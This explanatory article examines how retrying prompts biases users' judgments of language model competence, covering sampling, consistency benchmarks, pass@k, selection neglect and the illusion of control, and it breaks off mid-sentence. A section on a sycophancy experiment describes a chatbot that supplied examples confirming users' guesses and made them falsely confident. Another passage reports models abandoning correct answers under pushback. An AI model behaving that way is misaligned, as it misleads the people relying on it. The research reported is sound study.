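# How repeated prompting distorts users' judgments of language model competence

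## Why the same request gets different answers, and what competence means

A language model is a program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. If a user asks one of them the same thing twice, the two answers will often differ, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in whether they are right. Many people respond to a poor answer with a retry, which is any further attempt at the same task after an answer the user did not accept. People who retry after bad answers and stop at good ones get an unrepresentative sample of what the model produces, so they may misjudge how well it performs. They could overrate it or underrate it, since they may remember a string of failures longer than the success that ended it. Psychologists studied related errors with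 lotteries, group initiations and slot machines long before chatbots existed, but it is unclear how much of that work applies to prompting.

### How a model picks its words

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and starts the next step from the longer text.

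A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The program divides each token's score s by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so the probability of token i is exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens. Suppose only two continuations are likely, and at T = 1 the right one has a probability of 70% and the wrong one 30%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at T = 2 about 60 to 40. As T approaches zero, the probability of the likelier continuation approaches 100%, which makes the model repeatable but not necessarily right. If the wrong continuation had started with the 70%, the model would make the same error every time at a temperature of zero.

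Each token depends on the ones before it, so one token sampled early can determine the whole answer. A model that starts a solution with the wrong method tends to continue with it, but may start with the right one when given the same prompt again.

In practice, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which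 can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. With arithmetic routines unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Users of many current models cannot set the temperature at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer the setting.

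### How consistent current models are

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), which collected 100 research-level mathematics questions, each with one definite answer, from 49 mathematicians. In May 2026 a data company put every question to each of three models 20 times.

| Model | Correct runs, of all 2,000 | Questions solved at least once | Questions solved all 20 times |
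|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 answered 48 of the 100 questions correctly on some attempts but not on others, so one attempt at those questions is a poor predictor of the next. Two things make this figure look worse than everyday use would. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three out of five models had answered it correctly, which excluded easy ones. Also, 31% of GPT-5.5's runs ended without any answer, so some of the inconsistency comes from unfinished work rather than wrong mathematics. Newer models do much better on the same questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 with web search and code execution switched on, but it had only one attempt at each, so the result doesn't measure its consistency.

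Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks of several steps. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Scores stayed low even for models from 2026, and overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months in which accuracy rose a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is less surprising given that steady failure counts as consistency.

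Not every task varies this much. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey items as a described respondent would, ten times per profile at a temperature of 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers each time, with agreement coefficients of at least 0.97 out of 1, while GPT-5.4-mini fell to 0.60 on one item. Open-ended tasks can vary much more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. About three quarters of the themes in a typical pair of runs had no counterpart in the other run. The researchers were comparing the model alone with their own production system. They measured only stability, and two different lists of themes might both be reasonable.

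### Three things "competent" can mean

The columns of the Leipzig table correspond to three measures. The first-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single answer to a given kind of request is correct or usable. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All-k success, which researchers usually write pass^k, is the probability that every one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, then

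pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k success = p^k

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.7, then it fails all k = 5 independent attempts with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so pass@5 is 99.8%. The same model succeeds on all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

A user who says this model always succeeds eventually is nearly right. But if the same user leaves it five such jobs overnight and uses the results without reading them, all five will be right about one time in six. Users can also underestimate the model. Someone who sees it miss one job in a batch of five and concludes that it cannot do this kind of work has judged it by all-5 success and overlooked that seven in ten first attempts are fine.

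The right measure depends on the use. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and all-k success for agents that face customers. But pass@k is only useful if somebody can recognise the good answer. The Leipzig organisers had an answer key, but a user who asks a factual question because they do not know the answer has none, so five attempts may only give them five candidates without showing which is right.

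The measures can rank models differently. In the Leipzig results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more questions at least once than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but had fewer correct runs and solved fewer questions every time. The difference is starker in one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows. Over eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model passed 17 at least once and six all eight times. A user who can check results and retry easily has some reason to prefer the Gemini model, but Opus is the better choice for a user who cannot.

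The p in the formulas must be for one particular request, not an average over many. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of its Leipzig runs. If it had had a 52% chance on each of the 100 questions, it would almost certainly have solved every question at least once in 20 attempts and none of them all 20 times. It actually solved 75 at least once and 27 all 20 times, because its chance of success was close to zero on some questions and close to 100% on others. A user who relies on a general impression ("it gets about half of these") will therefore expect too much from retrying a hard request and worry too much about an easy one.

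### Which retries are fresh attempts

Attempts are independent when the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Regeneration, a retry with the prompt unchanged, comes closest because the model starts again from the same text with new random draws. *Bank-World* rightly requires attempts to be independent and alike for a fixed task and a fixed setup. A failed attempt does not change the next one's chances, but it is evidence that the request is hard for this model, so after four failures a user should expect less of the fifth attempt. When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, *UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction. If the correlation between outcomes is ρ, k attempts are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five attempts are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

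Re-prompting, a retry with changed wording or an added correction, can change p itself. Sometimes the user intends this, as when they supply a missing detail, but rewording can change p even when the meaning stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually changed by five points or less, but some models' answers to more than a fifth of the questions on a test switched between right and wrong. These models are now old (GPT-4.1 was among the newest), so the size of the effect may have changed. When a user re-prompts in a new conversation, the answer is drawn separately from the earlier ones, but from a different distribution.

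When a user corrects a model in the same conversation, the new answer is not independent of the first, because the model computes it from text that includes the rejected answer and the user's complaint. This helps when the complaint contains useful information, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with counterarguments to answers they had got right, and the share of correct answers they abandoned differed by 80 percentage points between the steadiest model and the least steady. If a model is among the less steady ones, a changed answer after "that's wrong" is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

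Switching models escapes the old conversation, but different models tend to fail in the same places. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 successive requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, against the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. The September results in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* suggest a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 of the 100 questions, but only four of the nine that GPT-6 Astra had missed. Four out of nine is still a decent success rate for a second request, though it is well below 85%, and nine questions is a small sample.

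### How often people ask again

Adobe Express is a web tool for designing things like invitations and posters. Users can search a gallery for templates or ask an AI assistant to make or edit a design. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2027) analysed Adobe Express sessions from August 2026 and found that users reformulated their requests at a rate of 44.4% in the assistant's chat, compared with 33.1% in gallery search.

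Liang and colleagues, who work at Adobe, attribute the higher rate of repeat prompting in chat to ordinary refinement rather than more frequent failure. In the gallery, they argue, a new query means that the templates offered were not relevant. In chat, the user mostly has a design on the screen and wants to change it, with requests like "make it bluer". Many of these requests are not retries, because the user has accepted the draft as something to build on. The explanation is plausible, but they infer it from how rarely chat prompts trigger a template search, and they don't report how many prompts are complaints and how many are refinements. The higher rate also doesn't hold for the assistant as a whole, whose rate was 31.2%, slightly below the gallery's. A low rate doesn't prove quality either, since a user who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

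Even single messages can have this ambiguity. In one case, a user asked for 20 more camp themes, told the model to make them creative, and then asked for another 20. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classes this as a "re-attempt without feedback." The user may have found the ideas dull, or may have liked them and wanted a longer list. Developers who use retries as training signals have to guess which explanation is right.

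The best figures for chatbots in general come from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. An automated classifier found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. Within those conversations, users most often made a repair, such as correcting the model or supplying something it lacked (also 49.7%). They repeated or restated the request in 22.3% and restarted in 0.8%. Roughly a quarter of all conversations therefore included a repair, and a ninth included a repeated or restated request. Restarts are probably more common, because the data do not link a conversation to a new one that the user opens elsewhere, and the categories have no separate entry for regeneration. The classifier rated 61.8% of repairs as leading to a productive outcome.

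In a small survey in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually correct a chatbot by sending a follow-up message, and 23.5% said they restart. Those percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests a sample of 17 people or a small multiple of that. The most common way of asking again therefore seems to be a follow-up in the same conversation, where the formulas for independent attempts fit worst. A user's history with a model will mix corrected drafts, reworded requests and occasional fresh starts, with few independent repetitions from which to estimate anything.

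Users form an opinion of a model's competence after many retries, but it is unclear which measure that opinion tracks. It might be close to the first-attempt success rate if they keep some count of the failures, although stopping at the first good answer can bias even a careful count. It might be closer to pass@k if they mainly remember the answer they ended up using. One bad evening of retries might also push it below both.

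## What stopping at the first good answer does to the apparent success rate

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a certain kind of task. A user tries every task up to five times and stops at the first good answer, a habit called selective retry. Assume that attempts are independent, that all the tasks are equally hard, and that the user can always tell a good answer from a bad one. Even with a perfect memory and no feelings about the model, this user could estimate a success rate well above 30%, depending on what they count.

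### Counting tasks, sessions or attempts

Of 100 tasks, 30 succeed on the first try. The user retries the other 70, and 30% of those, or 21, succeed. The third try adds about 15 tasks, the fourth 10 and the fifth 7, for a total of 83. A user who mainly remembers how each task ended will think the model succeeds about five times out of six. That is accurate for the model with five tries, a measure known as pass@5, but the next answer still has only a 30% chance of being good.

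A more careful user might remember how many tries each task took. Call all the attempts at one task a session. A session that succeeds at once has a success rate of 1, one that succeeds on the second try has a rate of 1/2, and so on. Averaging these rates sounds reasonable, but it doesn't give 30% either. If the user keeps going until something works, the chance that a session takes exactly n tries is p(1 − p)^(n−1), and its success rate is 1/n. The average over sessions is therefore

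Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)/n = −p ln(p)/(1 − p)

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right-hand side follows because the series Σ xⁿ/n adds up to −ln(1 − x), here with x = 1 − p. For p = 0.3 this gives 0.3 × 1.204/0.7, or about 0.52. With a limit of five tries the average is slightly lower, at 0.49.

The average of the sessions' success rates is too high because it gives every session the same weight. A session with one success and no failures counts as much as a session with one success and six failures, so each failure in a long session has little effect on the average.

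Dividing all successes by all attempts removes the problem. With a limit of five, the user makes 100 first attempts, 70 second attempts, 49 third attempts, 34 fourth attempts and 24 fifth attempts, or 277 in total. They got 83 good answers, and 83/277 is 0.3. Every attempt had a 30% chance when the user made it, and a decision to stop afterwards cannot change that. (With only a few tasks, even this ratio tends to be a little high. After ten tasks that the user pursues until they succeed, it averages about 0.32.)

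| Chance of success per attempt | Tasks solved within five tries | Average of session rates, no limit on tries | Successes divided by all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 30% | 83% | 52% | 30% |
| 50% | 97% | 69% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 83% | 70% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

Counting solved tasks also makes good and mediocre models hard to tell apart. Someone who switches from a model that succeeds on half of its attempts to one that succeeds on 90% will see the share of solved tasks rise only from 97% to almost 100%. They may notice that the work goes faster, since the average task now takes 1.1 attempts instead of 1.9.

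### When some tasks are harder than others

The tally of all attempts is reliable only if the tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, as GPT-5.5's uneven results on the Leipzig questions showed. As a simpler example, suppose that half of a user's tasks are easy for the model (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). The first-attempt success rate is then 50%.

A user might have 50 easy tasks, which succeed on 90% of tries, and 50 hard ones, which succeed on 10%. The first try solves 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, leaving 5 easy and 45 hard. The second try solves an average of 4.5 of each kind, or 9 of the remaining 50, so the success rate drops from 50% to 18%. After two failures it drops to 11%. The model is exactly as good as before, but the rate falls because the first round removed most of the easy tasks.

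A user who retries therefore spends most of their time on the tasks the model is worst at. If they stop after five tries, the 100 tasks take about 260 attempts, and 205 of those go to the hard half. The same history now supports very different estimates:

| What the user counts | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ended in a good answer | 70% |
| Average of session rates | 58% |
| First attempts only | 50% |
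| All attempts | 27% |
| Retries only | 13% |

Users who mostly remember the finished work will overrate the model's first attempts, and those who mostly remember retrying will underrate them. The 27% figure can be used to estimate how often this user will see a bad answer, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to give the model a new task. The success rate on first attempts is the right number for that decision under any retry policy, because users decide whether to retry only after the first attempt.

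These figures are for regeneration, and second tries could succeed much more than 18% of the time if the user adds a missing detail to the prompt. But we should expect a low success rate on retries even from a model that does well on first attempts, so it is weak evidence that the model is bad overall.

### Quitting early

The user described so far retries after every failure, but other people give up, which biases their estimates downwards. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then would not sit on a cold one either. The bias arises because people who underrate a model stop using it and don't see the successes that would correct their estimate, while people who overrate it keep using it and run into failures that correct theirs.

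Suppose that a model succeeds on half of first attempts, and that each new user gives it two tasks and leaves for good if both fail. A quarter of users will leave, having seen no successes. The others, given enough tasks, will learn that the rate is about 50%. In the long run, the average estimate across all users is 37.5%, because those who left estimate 0% and nobody overestimates the rate. The effect is smaller with a better model. If 70% of first attempts succeed, 9% of users leave and the average estimate is 64%. Users who leave also won't learn from their own experience if newer versions succeed where the old one failed.

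Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that people can end up with estimates that are too low even if they don't quit after a bad start but only collect less evidence. In his example, a learner draws two numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the numbers is then −0.141 in expectation, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten new draws dilute a good start more than one new draw dilutes a bad one. An initial average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3.

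If the learner does the opposite, drawing ten more after a bad start and one more after a good one, the bias is the same size but positive. Denrell proved that the direction of the bias holds for any distribution with a finite mean, as long as the second sample always has at least one draw and its size consistently rises, or consistently falls, with the first average. Selective retry doesn't quite meet these conditions, because the user stops drawing after a success, but it also biases the estimate upward. The same person can therefore have both biases. Someone might keep retrying when writing code, and overrate the model there, but avoid it for legal questions after two bad answers.

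Rational reasoning only partly solves this. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, who start with a correct view of how good such options tend to be and weigh all their evidence properly. Their beliefs are right on average. But if they collect more evidence after good starts, most end up below that average, while a minority end up further above it (this result assumes normal distributions). So if a survey found that most users rate a model below the average for such models, that would not show that they had reasoned badly.

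### When the user's check is imperfect

The user in these examples always recognised a good answer. Suppose instead that they accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, but most people will accept some wrong answers.

If every task has p = 0.3, then out of 100 answers the user accepts 28.5 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. About 67% of the accepted answers are right, whether they came on the first try or the tenth. The check more than doubles the share of right answers. But a user who retries until satisfied will end every task with an answer they believe is right, and about a third of those answers will be wrong.

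In the mix of easy and hard tasks, the share of accepted answers that are right falls with each try. On the first try, 50 of 100 answers are right, and the user accepts 47.5 of those and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. So 47.5 of the 57.5 accepted answers, or 83%, are right.

For later tries, the first step is to work out how often the user rejects an answer, because only rejected tasks get another try:

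- On an easy task, they reject 5% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so the chance of a rejection is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125.
- On a hard task, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.725.

The user rejects three answers in a row with probability 0.125³, or about 0.002, on an easy task and 0.725³, or about 0.381, on a hard one. Out of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, about 0.1 easy ones and 19 hard ones reach a fourth try. Almost all the remaining tasks are hard, so the fourth answer is right only 10.4% of the time. Out of 100 fourth answers, the user accepts 9.9 right ones (95% of 10.4) and 17.9 wrong ones (20% of 89.6), so an accepted fourth answer is right 36% of the time (9.9/27.8).

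| Try | Chance that the answer is right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 36% |

An answer found after three rejections has passed the same check as a first answer would have, not a stricter one. But by the fourth try there are almost nine wrong answers for every right one, so even a fairly good check lets through more wrong answers than right ones. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false alarms.

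How much this matters depends on the task. Users who can run the code or check the sum may accept almost no wrong answers, so an answer they accept is trustworthy on any try. Users who are asking because they don't know the answer may accept far more than 20% of the wrong ones. Adding information to the prompt can also make accepted answers more reliable. If the fourth prompt includes a file that the model had lacked, and this raises the chance of a right answer to 50%, an accepted answer is again right 83% of the time.

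### Whether people correct for what they do not see

A user who knew how they had filtered the answers could in principle correct for the filtering. Treating a filtered sample as if it were representative is called selection neglect. Experiments on it mostly involve numbers and investments, and in most of them someone other than the participant does the filtering.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for accurately estimating their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others if needed to reach three, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

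In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. Participants who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" then saw the other three high numbers. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70 in this game, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. In a control group, the screen showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the mean estimate was 109.8. Without those 70s it was 119.4, about halfway between the best estimate and the naive estimate of 130.

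Few people took the halfway position. Across several versions of the experiment, 60% of participants most often gave either the fully correct estimate or the fully naive one. Almost 80% could say what numbers above or below 100 would average, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Many participants seem not to have thought about the hidden numbers. Enke got similar results when the computer hid numbers at random, which removes the need to reason about filtering.

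Enke found that people corrected more when a one-line hint told them to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, the hint reduced the median from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. People also corrected more when there were fewer numbers to average or when the numbers were simpler, even though working out the hidden ones was no easier. But participants who first practiced for six rounds, learning the true answer after each pair, still neglected the hidden numbers as much as anyone else. This is a reason to doubt that users will fix their impressions through experience alone.

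Investors make the same error with mutual fund advertisements. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that companies advertise their better-performing funds, and that both novice investors and financial professionals responded as if those funds were typical. In the first of their two experiments, which Taha (2015) describes in *Selling the Outlier*, participants saw an advertisement for two funds that had beaten the stock market. Some read that the company ran only those two funds, while others read nothing about how many it ran. Both groups thought equally well of the company and were equally willing to invest in its next fund, although the second group had reason to suspect that they were seeing the best of many.

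The second experiment used Fidelity, a large, well-known fund company. Participants who were reminded that it ran 30 growth funds were less impressed by the two in the advertisement. Yet the participants already knew how such advertisements work. All but one agreed that Fidelity probably picks funds with above-average results, and 77% said in their own words that it advertises its best ones. As in Enke's experiment, people had the knowledge they needed but used it more when something brought the missing cases to mind.

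People are sometimes skeptical of selected results, especially extreme ones. Taha also describes a study for the US Federal Trade Commission that showed people testimonials for a weight-loss product. When the testimonials described losses of 24 to 36 pounds, 67% of participants believed that a new user could expect to lose at least 20. When the losses were twice as large, 39% still believed that a new user could expect to lose at least 40.

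Other people's good judgment can also create selection. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had participants learn about investments from other people's outcomes. They found strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other people were more sophisticated, probably because sophisticated investors turn down more of the bad projects and so the outcomes others see look better. By analogy, someone who sees only the answers careful colleagues kept might form a higher opinion of a model than those colleagues have.

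These experiments hid failures from their participants, but a user who retries reads, or at least glances at, each bad answer before rejecting it. The bias would then have to come from how the user remembers or weighs the answers, and there is less evidence on that.

The closest work is Coenen and Gureckis's *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling*. In their first experiment, 276 people turned over cards from decks of red and blue cards, and each card cost them five cents of a possible two-dollar bonus. Some had to say which colour was more common, and others had to estimate the proportion of each. Those naming the more common colour often stopped after a short run of one colour but continued if the first few cards were mixed, so many of their samples were all red or all blue.

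In the second experiment, 58 people looked at test answers from 100 students of two teachers, whose students averaged 70% and 30% respectively. They decided when to stop looking at each student's answers, and at the end they estimated how good each teacher's students were. Among participants who only had to judge whether each student was mostly right or mostly wrong, the average of the per-student scores was more extreme than the pooled average of all answers. The gap between 52% and 30% at the start of this section arises in the same way, except that selective retry stops only at successes, while these participants stopped at clear results in either direction. Their final estimates were biased toward the distorted average, as expected, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the researchers thought the experiment might have been too small. Their paper *The distorting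 effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (2021) reports that people's estimates are biased in this way.

People may well make this error with samples they collected themselves. *Beware of samples!* (Fiedler, 2000) argued that samples tend to be skewed by what is close or attention-grabbing, and that people lack the ability to notice this and adjust for it. In a later study of group decisions, *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler and colleagues reported that arguments gained influence merely by being repeated, sometimes even after people had been warned about repetition. Enke's hint and the reminder about Fidelity's 30 funds worked better than these warnings, perhaps because they pointed to specific missing cases instead of only telling people to be careful. Showing chatbot users a count of rejected answers next to the accepted one might help in the same way, but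 that is a guess from experiments on other things.

### When the model does the selecting

In selective retry, the user filters the model's output, but a model can also do the filtering by producing evidence that fits what the user already believes. Researchers call a model's general tendency to agree with users sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested its effect on 557 people with a variant of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their current guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They also got a new example in each of the first two rounds.

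The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming example is 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one is 2, 8, 14. Both follow the true rule, but only the second shows that the guess is too narrow.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
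| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant, free choice of examples | 11.8% | not stated |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instructions about which examples to give had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. People became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. Batista and Griffiths point out that this can happen even if the user is unbiased. Someone who believes the examples are a fair sample has sound reason to trust their guess more with each one that fits. But the chatbot chose the examples because they fitted the guess, so they are no evidence of whether it is right.

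The comparison between default behaviour and random numbers is the most striking, but it was exploratory and dropout was uneven. About 16% of people who got random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those who got confirming examples. This difference in dropout is probably too small to explain a 62-point gap in confidence. The puzzle was also abstract, participants had little at stake, and newer models may choose their examples differently.

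The participants were not retrying a failed request, and the experiment measured confidence in a guess, not in the model. Still, it suggests one way the user's check in the earlier example could get worse over a conversation. When users complain about an answer, they often reveal what they expected. If the model's next answer fits that expectation without being any more likely to be right, the user will find it harder to reject. In the mix of easy and hard tasks, if the user accepted 40% of wrong answers on the fourth try instead of 20%, an answer accepted on that try would be right 22% of the time instead of 36%.

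## How repeated attempts create a feeling of control

The calculations so far treated every retry as another draw from the model, but many users don't see retries that way. Someone who rewords a failed prompt and then gets a good answer may credit the new wording, even if the old prompt would have worked on a second try. Psychologists call this error an illusion of control, believing that one's actions influence an outcome more than they do. It can distort judgments of a model's competence, because users who think they know how to get good answers will expect more from the next attempt than the success rate justifies. Nearly all the evidence for the illusion comes from studies of lotteries, coin tosses and imaginary medicines, and some of the best-known results have not held up well.

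### Lottery tickets and card games

The term comes from *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975). Langer proposed that people become too confident in a game of chance if it has features of a game of skill, such as a choice to make, an opponent, or familiar materials. In one of her six studies, participants cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous. Nervousness cannot affect which card comes up, but participants bet almost 50% more against the nervous opponent, according to the online encyclopedia entry *illusion of control*.

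Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe two of the lottery studies. In the first, 53 office workers bought $1 tickets with pictures of football players on them. Of these, 27 chose their ticket and 26 took the one they were handed. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. In the second, participants learned their three-digit number either all at once or one digit a day. Later they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had received a digit a day, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

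Prices and refusals to swap are only indirect evidence of what people believe about their odds. A ticket holder might ask for a higher price because they like the player on the card, or because they would hate to see a ticket they had picked win for someone else. The study with three-digit numbers gives slightly more direct evidence, because the people who got one digit a day also said they were more confident of winning.

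Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, combined the later experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in a condition designed to produce the illusion scored higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition. But the experiments measured such different things that Stefan and David doubted they were all about the same phenomenon. The average therefore doesn't show which features of a situation cause the illusion, or whether prompting has them.

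### Early success and late success

Langer and Roth (1975) tested whether the order of wins and losses affects people's feeling of control. Participants called 30 coin tosses, and the experimenters arranged for everyone to win exactly 15. One group won seven of the first eight tosses, another won only two, and a third had wins spread throughout. Afterwards, the group with early wins rated its ability to predict coin tosses highest.

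Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the study online with 289 people and the same sequences. People with early wins thought they had called about 1.5 more tosses correctly than people with late wins did, and they expected to get almost six more right out of the next 100. The effects were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on four of the five questions, compared with an average of 0.89 in four earlier studies of outcome order, and zero on the question about improving with practice. None of the five comparisons between early and late wins met the evidence threshold the researchers had set in advance, though three gave weaker evidence of a difference. The team's second experiment found the effect again, according to the replication database FORRT. Eben and colleagues suggest that the original effect may have been larger because participants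 watched a real coin in the air and might have believed they could tell from its flight how it would land.

A successful retry session has the opposite order, with failures first and a success at the end. In *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro, 2013), 334 participants played a football-themed gambling game in which they chose a player and told him where to kick. Their choices had no effect, and everyone scored on 8 of 48 kicks. Participants credited their own skill and strategy most when the goals came mainly towards the end. This may be because late success looks like learning, as an earlier researcher had proposed.

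Ejova and colleagues also criticise the coin-toss study because participants reported how many tosses they remembered getting right and how well they could predict, but not how much control they felt. Four of the five earlier experiments that Ejova and colleagues reviewed, though, had found a stronger illusion after early wins. It is therefore unsettled whether early or late wins have the stronger effect. Both effects may occur in prompting, on different timescales. Early luck with a new model could make a user feel skilled from the start, and each session that ends in a good answer could feel like progress.

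The number of successes matters too. ScienceBlog reported on five experiments in which more than 12,000 people predicted five fair coin tosses. Those who happened to guess more tosses correctly became more optimistic.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether an action works, one has to know what happens without it. Psychologists measure this with contingency, the difference between two probabilities:

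contingency = P(success, given the action) − P(success, without the action)

Imagine a user who has retried 30 failed requests of similar difficulty, rewording the prompt in 20 cases and leaving it unchanged in 10.

| Type of retry | Good answers | Bad answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reworded | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Prompt unchanged | 7 | 3 | 70% |

The contingency is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so these results give no reason to think that rewording helps. But the user can remember 14 times when they reworded a prompt and got a good answer, twice as many as for unchanged prompts. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of their group's experiments on such judgments. People tend to give extra weight to cases where the action and the success occur together, and often see an effect when the contingency is zero.

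Small samples add to the problem. If both kinds of retry succeed 70% of the time, the observed success rates for 20 attempts of one kind and 10 of the other will still differ by 20 percentage points or more about a third of the time. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people's false reports of control followed chance correlations like these. Simulations showed that sensitivity to such correlations was enough to produce the illusion without any further bias. A user can therefore believe in a useless trick because it worked better in the few cases they saw.

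A user who rewords the prompt after every failure never learns how often the old prompt would have worked if they had pressed "regenerate" instead. If 70% of the reworded prompts succeed, the user might assume that the old prompts would all have failed again, since they had just failed, and credit rewording with the entire 70% success rate.

Comparing reworded retries with first attempts leads to a different mistake. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, the success rate drops from 50% on first attempts to 18% on second ones because most of the remaining tasks are hard. If the user rewords the prompt on every second attempt and the rewording has no effect, the apparent contingency is 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.32, which makes rewording look harmful. A fair test has to compare reworded and unchanged retries of requests that have already failed the same number of times.

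A simple model of learning shows how the missing comparison could mislead someone with no wish to feel in control. Matute and colleagues simulated experiments with zero contingency using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which adjusts associations in proportion to how wrong the last prediction was. The prediction is the sum of the strengths of everything present. On a trial with the action, the rule makes two adjustments:

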